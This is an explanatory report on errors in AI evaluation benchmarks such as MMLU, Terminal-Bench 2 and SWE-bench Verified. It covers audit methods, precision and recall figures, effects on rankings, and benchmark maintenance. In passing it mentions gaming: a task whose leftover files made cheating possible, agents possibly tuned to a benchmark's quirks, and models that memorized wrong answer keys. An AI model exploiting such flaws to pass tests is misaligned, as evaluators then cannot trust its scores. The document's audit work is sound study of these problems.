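The review found label errors on about 10.5% of the pages. Roughly half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and most of the rest belonged in a different category. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31% for letters. When the auditors moved a letter to another category, they usually chose "memo".

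These verdicts have no independent standard, so the best available test is whether reviewers agree. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two reviewers. Some of the errors also depend on the auditors' own rules. For example, a bank check labeled "invoice" counts as an error only because the auditors had assigned checks to "budget". The share of errors that the review caught is unknown, because the lead reread only a sample of the pages that students had approved.

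An auditor who only wants the error rate can read far fewer pages. An earlier sample of 16,000 pages gave a rate of 8.1%, excluding pages that fitted more than one category, and the comparable rate in the full review was 9.0%. The full review was necessary to correct individual labels, and it also revealed patterns that the sample had missed. For example, press releases were filed under both "news article" and "presentation", and were more common under "presentation".

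### Asking several models the same question

Auditors can save work by putting every question to several models and having people check the ones where the models agree with one another but not with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, did this for 5,406 MMLU questions. They used 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key's.

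One of the 69 questions asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That answer is right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The experts who worked with Gema and colleagues on MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 69 answer keys. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 of the other 35 and could not settle the remaining six. The method's precision was therefore at least 91% (63 of 69). The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 settled cases. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and in the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

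The method missed most of the known errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys, a recall of 40%. Even if each of the 12 models independently gave the correct answer to 93% of the questions with wrong keys, all 12 would do so on only 42% of them (0.93¹²).

Experts miss errors too. If the MMLU-Redux experts read all 5,406 questions, they missed 29 of the 63 wrong keys that the models exposed, a recall of 54% on those keys. Ecologists use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many animals both missed. Here the experts found 85 wrong keys and the models exposed 63, with 34 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 158 (85 × 63 ÷ 34). The two searches together found 114 of them. The true total would be higher if both searches tended to find the same obvious errors.

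An auditor can catch more errors by flagging a question when most models, rather than all, contradict the answer key. The auditor then has more questions to check, and probably a smaller share of them contain real errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied both kinds of rule to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. The models unanimously contradicted the key on 8.9% of the questions, while looser rules flagged 23.9%.

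The 91% precision on MMLU would probably be lower on a much harder test. MMLU is easy for current models, so when they all reject an answer key, the key is usually wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical question it examined. When all eight agreed, their answer contradicted the key 13 to 22% of the time on three widely used benchmarks and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, which is meant for experts. Some of those keys may be wrong, but probably not most of them.

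### Response patterns across many models

Models' answers can reveal a bad question even when the models disagree. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a whole test. On a sound question, the weaker models should be more likely to fail than the stronger ones. If only the two weakest models are marked correct, the answer key may be wrong.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) presents a way to search for such patterns. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One statistic measures how well the results on a question match the models' total scores. Two others measure whether models that pass one question tend to pass another. If the test measures a single ability, none of these relationships should be negative. The method ranks questions by how far they depart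 from the expected pattern, and experts review the highest-ranked questions first.

This method takes little compute when the results already exist. For instance, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a public table of 71 models' results on 13,868 MMLU questions, which an auditor can use without running any models.

Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed errors in up to 42 of the 50 questions (84%) that statistics ranked as most suspicious, according to Stanford AI Lab. The team also tested how well the statistics find known errors, using 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which people had already judged invalid. Many of the 88 ranked near the top of the list, but checking further down soon turned up fewer new ones. Each statistic also found different errors, so using only one would miss some.

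The assumption of a single ability can cause false alarms, because a sound question looks faulty if generally strong models do badly on its subject. A flag also doesn't show what is wrong with a question. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai examination questions, auditors needed a native speaker to see that some answers depended on cultural norms and that scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three.

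The Stanford team also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions before any person did, giving it the answer keys and some models' answers. About 30 questions were invalid, nearly all because the grader rejected correct answers over their format, such as "$4.00" instead of "4". The team reports that o1's precision, the share of its flagged questions that were invalid, was 98%. That figure may instead be its accuracy over all 100 questions, because with at most about 30 correct flags, a single false alarm would have lowered its precision to about 97% or lower. Formatting faults are much easier to recognize than a wrong answer in virology.

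Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more detailed model of how ability affects results. Item response theory comes from the study of human examinations. In their version, the probability that a model matches the key is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The floor *c* is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. On a sound item, *d* is close to 1 even if the item is hard, because a strong enough model will get it right. If the key is wrong, models match it less often as they get stronger, so *d* is low.

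Estimates of *d* can be unstable, so Land and Bikel fit each item twice. One fit sets *d* to 1, so the curve can rise with ability, and the other sets it to 0, so the curve can only fall. The program flags the item if the falling curve fits the results better. For example, it would flag a four-option question if weak models matched the key 30% of the time and strong models matched it 2% of the time.

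They applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. A falling curve fit 874 items better, and 81% of those were either mislabeled or had no objectively best answer. Only 3% of the unflagged items had either fault, but there were far more of them. These figures imply that the method found a little over half of the faulty items.

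Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models contradict the answer key is much simpler and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% among the top 200. Counting contradictions from all the models gave 73.5%. Most of the useful information therefore comes from knowing which models are strong.

But the verdicts on Land and Bikel's flags came from GPT-5.4, not from people. It combined several strong models' judgments of the recorded answer and its main alternative. If strong models share a mistake, their answers can cause the program to flag a good item, and their judgments can then confirm the flag. The 95% is therefore weaker evidence than the 91% on MMLU, where researchers decided which keys were wrong.

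### Why consistent errors escape detection

Methods that rely on models' answers work poorly if the models have learned the errors. Larson and Leach explain this for confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues' method, which uses a model trained on labels from the same dataset. When labeling mistakes are rare and scattered, the model learns the correct rule and its predictions expose the mistakes. In RVL-CDIP, the mistakes are frequent and follow a pattern. If many memos are labeled "letter", the model learns to label such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels.

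The best published model matches 98.8% of RVL-CDIP's test labels, so its predictions differ from only 1.2% of them. If 10.5% of the test labels are faulty, checking every mismatch would find at most about 11% of the faulty ones (1.2 ÷ 10.5).

Some of the pages contain only a notice that an image is not available online. These pages belong in none of the 16 categories, but most are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. Where the page already has that label, comparing predictions with labels does not reveal the error. The comparison does flag the 11 pages with other labels, but an auditor who accepted the predicted label would replace one wrong label with another.

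Developers don't deliberately train language models to reproduce MMLU's answer key, so disagreement with it is more informative. Contamination weakens this advantage, since a model that has memorized a wrong key will not contradict it. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that scores other models' replies) that may have done something like this. It agreed with the recorded answer on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabeled, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark as possible causes.

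### How an audit agent works

Models' answers to a multiple-choice question can suggest that its answer key is wrong, but a coding task may instead have a faulty test file or lack a program it needs. Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) to look for these faults as well as wrong answer keys.

The user gives ABA a benchmark's name and web address. One agent downloads the files and records each task in a standard format, with the text of the instructions and the locations of the tests, the environment and any reference solution. A second agent then examines each task by running commands to open and search the files. It applies the same written criteria to every benchmark, whether the tasks are chemistry questions or software repairs.

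For each fault, the agent records whether it lies in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation, and rates its severity. A fault is major if it makes the task unsolvable and minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it. The agent must also explain how the fault would affect grading, suggest a repair, and cite the files that support its claim, so that a reviewer can go straight to the relevant line of a test.

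ABA has two modes. In static mode, the agent gets only the task and its grading materials. In trajectory mode, it also gets records of models' earlier attempts and the test results. Those records can reveal faults that are hard to see in the files, such as a program that runs out of memory.

Wang and colleagues ran the static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that five developers had cited in recent model releases and others that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025. The agent reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

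| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a reported major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Finding and using documents | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
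| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Mathematics had the lowest rate, probably because most problems ask for one number, which the grader only has to compare with the key. About 65% of the issues in mathematics concerned unclear instructions. In safety and alignment, 51% of the issues concerned evaluation. These benchmarks often grade answers with a language model or a list of criteria, and both can reject good answers or accept bad ones.

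### How often ABA is right

The table shows an AI agent's unconfirmed findings. To estimate the agent's precision, Wang and colleagues manually reviewed 56 major findings from 12 leading benchmarks. By a strict standard, 73% were correct, and 91% were at least partly correct. With only 56 findings, the 95% confidence interval for the strict figure is about 60% to 83%. In trajectory mode, 92% of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified met the strict standard.

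If 73% of the flagged tasks in all 168 benchmarks really had major issues, the overall rate would be about 19% instead of 25.7%. This adjustment is rough. Flagged tasks averaged 1.6 major findings each, so a task can still be faulty if one finding is wrong. ABA also misses some faults, which would push the true rate up.

The precision may also differ between fields. It could be lower in safety and alignment, because people often disagree about whether a judging rule is fair. But even if only a third of the flags in that field were right, its fault rate would fall from 42.2% to about 14%, still above the 13.2% reported for mathematics. Safety benchmarks therefore probably have more faults than mathematics benchmarks, although their exact rate is uncertain.

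The best test of ABA's recall uses fixes that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers proposed for 22 tasks without seeing ABA's findings. Four tasks needed only routine changes, and Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate issues in the other 18. Using Claude Opus 4.6 in trajectory mode, ABA found 14 of these issues (67%) by a strict standard and 17 (81%) counting partial matches. Only 58% of ABA's findings matched the maintainers' list by the strict standard, but that list was incomplete. The team reviewed 11 findings on seven other tasks and judged 73% of them correct.

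ABA's recall would probably have been lower in static mode. On benchmarks it audited in both modes, static mode caught an average of 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found. Wang and colleagues regard this overlap as support for static mode, but it also means that static mode missed nearly half of those issues. All the rates in the table come from static mode.

The audit tool BenchGuard also uses language models to compare a task's instructions, solution and grading materials. Its developers compiled lists of known issues in two scientific benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues ran ABA on the same tasks with the same model. The figures below include partial matches.

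| Benchmark (known issues) | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench (24) | ABA | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| BixBench (24) | BenchGuard | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | ABA | 91.7% | 51.9% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard | 91.7% | 58.1% |

By the strict standard, ABA found 15 of the BixBench issues and BenchGuard found 13. Each found 10 of the 12 issues in ScienceAgentBench. A two-issue difference is too small to show that either tool is better, and ABA's developers made the comparison themselves. ABA's clearer advantage is that its developers ran it on 168 benchmarks without rewriting its instructions for each one.

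Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, used a similar system to help repair Terminal-Bench 2. They added a third agent that challenges the auditor's verdict and runs the reference solution, and human maintainers make the final decision. Running the solution catches tasks that have stopped working since release, for example because a website or software package has changed. Reading the task's files alone can easily miss these faults, since the files may look correct.

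Buchanan and colleagues report a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, measured against the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired. This means the system flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28. The recall may be too high, because the system helped decide which tasks to repair. Even with that advantage, 15 of the 35 flags did not lead to a repair, so accepting every flag would have meant changing or discarding many sound tasks.

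### Whether auditing models share blind spots

An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models that take the test. If a mistake leads it to flag a correct answer key, a human reviewer can catch the false alarm. But if its mistake matches an error in the key, it won't flag the item, and nobody will review it. Human review of flagged items therefore improves precision but not recall.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the models tested on MMStar both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with the 26 to 27% expected by chance.

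Auditing with a model from another developer doesn't necessarily reduce shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google made errors more like those of a large Qwen model from Alibaba than a smaller Qwen model did, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The experiment was small, but it suggests that auditors should choose models by comparing their past errors rather than by developer.

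Buchanan and colleagues found that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed closely on the faults in Terminal-Bench 2, with a kappa of 0.80. Agreement "measures consistency rather than correctness," as they note, so both agents may usually have been right, or they may have tended to be wrong about the same tasks.

However, Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that leading models with similar scores still disagreed on 16 to 38% of the questions in two difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This is compatible with the MMStar result, because two models can often fail on different questions and still tend to choose the same wrong option when they fail on the same one. Comparing several models should therefore expose some errors that one model would miss, but not the errors that all of them share.

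Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys for 612 medical questions. The auditor did not see other models' answers and had to answer each question itself before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined every flag.

| Group of questions | Questions | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
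| All twelve models answered "correctly" | 60 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 upheld flags were for keys that were simply wrong. Most of the rest were for ambiguous questions or ones with another equally good answer. The last row could mean that a key is reliable when every model agrees with it, or that Claude shares any mistakes that the key and the twelve models have in common. Doctors would have to check the 60 questions without a model's help to tell these explanations apart.

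Terminal-Bench 2 is a better test because people had compiled the list of faults independently of ABA. ABA missed seven of those faults by the strict standard, which shows that people find some faults that a model doesn't. A shared false belief may have caused the misses, but the agent may instead have overlooked a file or judged a real fault too minor to report.

Giving a model new evidence seems to help more than telling it to be critical. *Unanimously Wrong* had a model re-answer medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 shared answers. When the researchers gave it documents with evidence against the shared answer, it changed 14 to 27% of the wrong answers and 3 to 6% of the correct ones.

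The most reliable way to measure what a search misses is to have people check a random sample of the items it did not flag. Suppose a tool flags 500 of a benchmark's 5,000 items and people confirm errors in 400 of them. They then read 300 of the 4,500 unflagged items and find errors in six, or 2%. About 90 errors probably remain among the unflagged items, so the tool's recall is around 82% (400 ÷ 490). The sample can also reveal errors where every model agrees with the answer key.

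## What errors do to scores and rankings, and whether they get corrected

Once auditors have estimated what share of a benchmark's items are faulty, a short formula gives the effect on a model's score. If *e* is the share of faulty items, *a* is the model's accuracy on the sound items and *b* is its pass rate on the faulty ones, then

observed score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*.

In MMLU, the share of faulty questions, *e*, is about 6.49%. A model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and gets no credit on the faulty ones scores 0.9351 × 95% = 88.8%. A second model that answers only 92% of the sound questions correctly, but has memorized the incorrect answer key for half of the faulty ones, scores 0.9351 × 92% + 0.0649 × 50% = 89.3% and ranks above the better model.

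The gap between two models' scores is (1 − *e*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *e*(*b*₁ − *b*₂). If both models pass the same share of the faulty items, the second term is zero and the errors only shrink the gap, here from 3 points to 2.8. If the weaker model passes more of the faulty items, it can catch up. The table shows how many more it must pass to cancel a one-point lead on the sound items.

| Share of faulty items | Example | Difference in *b* that cancels a one-point lead |
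|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | Average of ten older test sets | 29 points |
| 6.49% | MMLU | 14 points |
| 16.4% | SWE-bench Verified | 5 points |
| 30% | SWE-Bench Pro | 2 points |

Memorization can make *b* differ between models. So can an overly strict grader, if one model happens to write its answers in the form the grader accepts. One reward model in Land and Bikel's study agreed with wrong labels 40 percentage points more often than similar models did. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, that difference alone would give the model a two-point advantage in its score.

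Faulty questions also account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. The model with 95% accuracy on the sound questions fails 11.2% of MMLU, and more than half of those failures are on faulty questions. For a model with 40% accuracy on the sound questions, the share would be about a tenth.

### The case for tolerating errors

Most people look at benchmark scores to find out which model is better. Faulty questions should not change the ranking unless some models have an advantage on them, because every model takes the same test. Removing doubtful questions also makes the test smaller and therefore less precise. A score of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points with 300 questions and 1.4 points with 3,000, so a large test with a few bad questions may rank models better than a small, clean one.

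In their medical audit, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the 125 questions whose answer keys Claude had rejected, about 4% of their 3,076 questions. All twelve models' scores rose by two to three points, and the models' order stayed the same except that one tie broke. Northcutt and colleagues had likewise found that correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 left the rankings unchanged.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a similar result. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and the repaired version, 2.1. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 19 agents, this corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. No agent moved more than three places.

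The medical result is less reassuring than it looks because all twelve models had missed 65 of the 125 removed questions. Removing a question that every model missed raises all the scores but can't change their order, so only the other 60 could affect the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had tied with 2,671 correct answers each. Their new scores, 89.87% and 89.56%, imply that Flash had matched the answer key on 19 of the removed questions and Pro on 28. Even two models from the same developer scored differently on the faulty questions, though the difference was only large enough to break a tie.

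The audit also left out over 1,000 questions on which the four leading models agreed but at least one weaker model did not. On some of these, the leading models' answer may differ from the answer key while a weaker model's matches it, which is often a sign that the key is wrong. Correcting such keys would mostly widen the leaders' advantage, so the ranking might not change, but scores could change by more than two to three points.

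### When the order changes

Despite the high correlation, scores on Terminal-Bench changed unevenly across agents. A line fitted to the 19 agents gives a new score of 2.1 + 1.04 × the old one, so an agent previously scoring between 50% and 80% would typically gain four or five points. The increase of more than 10 points reported in the paper's abstract describes individual agents rather than the typical gain. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 finished more than seven points above the fitted line and climbed three places, while Codex running GPT-5.4 finished below the line. The two weakest agents scored lower than before.

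Five tasks caused most of the change. Their pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The repairs helped agents good enough to produce those solutions but did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. Some repairs also made tasks stricter and removed undeserved passes.

Rankings changed much more on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on the original version to second on the revised one, according to Stanford AI Lab. It must have lost marks on many more of the faulty questions than its rivals did. Wrong answer keys should hurt all strong models to a similar degree, so the grader is a more likely cause. Of the 30 or so faulty questions that the lab found among the first 100, about 28 had a grading problem, such as rejecting "$4.00" when the key was "4". A model that usually writes prices in full would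 repeatedly lose marks even when its arithmetic was correct. Strong models also score close together on GSM8K, so a difference of a few points can change a model's rank by many places.

The rank changes that Gema and colleagues report for MMLU are weaker evidence. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first on the virology questions once they dropped the faulty items, but 16th is its rank among all the models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and first is its rank among only ten models. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and on those the best and worst of the ten models differed by just three correct answers.

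Faulty questions can't explain another of their examples, GPT-4's drop on human sexuality from 91% on all the questions to 43% on the sound ones. Even if GPT-4 had passed every faulty question, about 84% of the subject's questions would have had to be faulty to produce that drop, and virology, the worst subject, had 57%. The two evaluations more likely differed in how they ran the model or read its answers. The MMLU results are good evidence that errors lower scores, but they don't show much about how errors affect the models' ranking. On virology, all ten models scored between 55% and 60% before the faulty questions were dropped and at least 86% afterwards.

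Wang and colleagues report that removing the tasks their audit agent had flagged raised average scores by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading system on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. Both averages appear to come from removing tasks with only minor faults as well as those with major ones. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, the top 15 systems gained about five points on SWE-bench Verified and three to nine on Terminal-Bench 2.

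Even the smaller gains may overstate the effect of errors, because removing tasks that models often fail raises scores whether the tasks are broken or just hard. Wang and colleagues checked whether their agent was simply flagging tasks that models failed, and found that it had also flagged many that models passed. The five-point gain has better support than the 9.9-point gain, because reviewers confirmed 92% of a sample of major findings on SWE-bench Verified by a strict standard, but only 63% of a sample of minor findings from 12 benchmarks.

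The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places whether only tasks with major faults were removed or those with minor faults were too. Further down, removing both kinds moved one system up eight places and another down eight, although only two points had separated them. On Terminal-Bench 2, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA, scored 81.8% and 74.7%. ForgeCode's lead shrank to 1.7 points without the tasks with major faults. Without any of the flagged tasks, the agents scored 88.2% and 88.4%, so ForgeCode must have passed many more of the flagged tasks. It may have been better at working around minor faults, which would be a real ability, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark's quirks.

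Errors at the rates found in MMLU are therefore tolerable when models are far apart and the grader treats their answers alike, but not when a point or two decides the winner or when someone compares a single model's score with a fixed threshold. In the threshold case, the points a model loses to errors matter even if other models lost points too.

### What follows a report of errors

The quickest response is for an outsider to publish a corrected edition, as Gema and colleagues did with MMLU-Redux and Alibaba did with HLE-Verified. This doesn't need the builders' consent, but it leaves the original in circulation. The MMLU answer key that Yue and Vance tested in 2026 still contained wrong answers that the MMLU-Redux experts had corrected.

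Corrected editions can also make it unclear which version of a benchmark a score refers to. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, published its own repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before version 2.1 came out. It reported that repairing the task environments alone changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points. A reader who sees only "Terminal-Bench 2" beside a score can't tell which of the three versions produced it.

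The benchmark's maintainers can instead repair the original. Within months of its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, who had helped build the benchmark, worked with colleagues to repair 28 of its 89 tasks. Z.ai's edition and other public reports had already flagged half of the repaired tasks, and the team's own audit found the rest.

The repaired tasks had various faults. One depended on a YouTube video that could disappear, so the maintainers put a copy in the task's files. Another had leftover files that made cheating possible. A third required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this until the maintainers added it.

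After a task is reported as broken, someone still has to work out the right fix. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed fixes only loosened the test until it accepted the solution it had rejected. If the fault is in the instructions, a looser test may stop rejecting valid solutions but start accepting wrong ones.

A third response is to stop using the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But the files remain available after one company stops using them, so anyone else can keep reporting scores.

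Many people keep using a version they know to be faulty. Nananukul and Kejriwal based their main results on all 3,076 medical questions, including the 125 flagged ones. They also left MedBullets, one of their benchmarks, as its builders had released it, with ten pairs of identically worded questions. For another benchmark, they used the same 1,000 questions as an earlier study so that readers could compare the results. That is a good reason to keep a faulty test, because a new edition has no older scores to compare with.

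If evaluators publish each model's answer to each question, anyone can recompute old scores with a corrected answer key. Land and Bikel have put the answers from their 114 models in a public database. Recomputing scores doesn't work when a repair changes the instructions, because the models might have responded differently, so Buchanan and colleagues had to run all 19 agents again.

### Errors copied into other benchmarks

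Builders often make new benchmarks from old ones, and the old errors can carry over. JudgeBench, for example, tests how well language models judge other models' work by asking them to pick the better of two responses to the same question. The labels in its knowledge section come from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, which contains some of MMLU's errors. If that key is wrong, a judge that picks the right response loses a point.

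Land and Bikel's method flagged 14 of the 97 JudgeBench knowledge items it could analyze (14%), compared with 3 to 7% in the benchmark's other three sections. About a fifth of the method's flags across all seven benchmarks were false alarms, and an item can be faulty for reasons unrelated to MMLU-Pro. But when Land and Bikel read flagged items themselves, they found wrong MMLU-Pro answer keys and GSM8K mistakes repeated in later benchmarks. Some of these errors appeared many times because the benchmark builders had generated several variants of the same item.

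JudgeBench checked its labels with a program and then a language model, and dropped any item on which the two disagreed. If both compared responses with the MMLU-Pro key, neither check would have caught the errors in that key. Correcting MMLU-Pro now wouldn't correct JudgeBench unless someone traced each item back to its original MMLU-Pro question.

Checking copied items before release can catch such errors. Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 existing benchmarks, reviewed 34 draft tasks by hand and found faults in at least 15. The faults included an HLE question with two plausible answers and a wrong reference answer from LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. Converting tasks to a common format could also introduce new faults, so a derived benchmark may have more errors than its sources.

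### Maintaining benchmarks like software

Buchanan and colleagues argue that benchmark developers, like programmers, should expect to find errors after release, and should therefore keep a public list of reports, test each proposed fix and issue numbered versions. Their main evidence is that nearly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 still needed repair after its release, even though the benchmark had already gone through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat its tests.

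Checking beforehand could not have prevented some of those faults, because in 12 of the 28 repaired tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed after release. In one, a protein database began to display certain components differently, which broke the reference solution. Dropping faulty tasks, as OpenAI did to make SWE-bench Verified, doesn't stop the remaining ones from breaking later. Adding new questions regularly, as the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench does, helps with contamination but doesn't repair the old ones.

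The audit system that Buchanan and colleagues used for the repairs can also run automatically whenever someone proposes a change to a task. It can suggest repairs but can't make them. Buchanan and colleagues want each release to have a version number, a digital fingerprint for every task and a public list of changes.

A version also has to specify the time and computing power that agents may use. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex software than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own agent program. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. The time limit thus changed that comparison by more than the repairs typically changed a score.

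Stanford AI Lab observes that builders rarely revise a benchmark after release. Maintenance is expensive because experts must review the tasks and evaluators must rerun many agents on each new version. Evaluators who can't afford the reruns will have scores from several versions that they can't compare directly. Leaving Terminal-Bench 2.0 unrevised wouldn't have kept its scores comparable either, because outside changes had already broken some of its tasks and made later runs harder than earlier ones.

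## Why evaluation datasets are checked by outsiders more than other safety work

Within months of Terminal-Bench 2.0's release, people had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. A reader who doubts a claim in an AI company's risk report can rarely check it in a similar way, because much of the evidence is inside the company. Contrasts like this suggest that outsiders find errors more readily in evaluation datasets than in other safety work.

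The argument for this claim has five premises:

1. Anyone can inspect a published dataset in full.
2. A checker can test each item on its own, so a small effort can produce a finding.
3. Checkers share a standard of correctness.
4. Many people use the dataset, and some of them gain when someone fixes an error.
5. A checker can state the finding as one number and publish it.

None of the five is true of every benchmark, and some are true of other safety artifacts as well.

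### Inspecting a dataset in full and item by item

Larson and Leach's volunteers could read all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP because the whole collection was public. Full access also lets someone doing a smaller audit draw a random sample instead of relying on what the builders choose to show.

But outsiders can't tell from the published items how the builders produced them. Gema and colleagues had to infer why so many of MMLU's virology answers were wrong, because the builders had documented little about their methods. Wang and colleagues point out that grading in newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench depends on what happens while a task runs, so even having every file may not be enough to check them.

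FutureHouse's objection to the question about the rarest noble gas illustrates the second premise. A chemist can see what is wrong with the answer "oganesson" without reading any other question in HLE. But the check is quick only for someone with the right knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that the experts who write modern tasks leave out context that seems obvious to them, and that general annotators can't supply it.

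Some flaws also appear only across many items. Gururangan and colleagues found a pattern across thousands of items in SNLI, but no incorrect items. More recently, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticized a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR uses it to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with 50% success. Witkin objects that the tasks are unlike real work because a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR had listed these differences itself. Witkin also objects that the human times came from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Checking whether each task is correct would not reveal either problem.

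### Agreeing on what is correct

Yue and Vance found that MMLU's answer key was wrong about how an imported entertainment system affects GDP, and they could appeal to the definition of GDP. Anyone who knows that definition will reach the same verdict. The three annotators who checked MMLU's formal logic questions for Gema and colleagues agreed perfectly.

People agree much less about whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. Benchmark builders usually collect three to five ratings of each example and treat the majority's choice as correct. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated different ways of spending a rating budget, using five real datasets on toxicity, safety and offensiveness. They concluded that more than ten raters per example are generally necessary to capture the range of opinion reliably, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks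 systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. An outsider who disputes one of these labels may only be adding another opinion.

The third premise is therefore weakest for many of the benchmarks that matter most to safety. Wang and colleagues' audit agent flagged major issues in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, but the team had already excluded benchmarks whose evaluation was inherently subjective, so the figure covers only safety benchmarks with an answer or grader to check against.

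Training can create a shared standard. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent. Safety raters might improve in the same way, but only if someone first decides what the rules should be.

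### Who gains from a correction

*Benchmarking Culture*, a machine-learning researcher's account of the field, says that machine learning "thrives on shared data with common tasks". When many groups report scores on the same dataset, an error affects all of them and gives some a reason to complain. FutureHouse's agents, for example, were losing points because some of HLE's answer keys were wrong. Benchmark results can also affect more than one company. Quanta Magazine describes how poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the American defense research agency, helped bring on a long decline in AI funding.

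This incentive is much weaker when a developer's own model passes a task it should have failed. Wide use can even delay an audit, because each user benefits from a corrected dataset but would rather someone else pay for the work.

The result of a finished audit is easy to pass on. Gema and colleagues could tell MMLU's users that about 6.49% of its questions had errors. OpenAI's figure of "roughly 30 percent" for SWE-Bench Pro soon appeared in general commentary such as *The Automated Understudy*. A short result is also easy to repeat without its qualifications, as happened with OpenAI's 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified.

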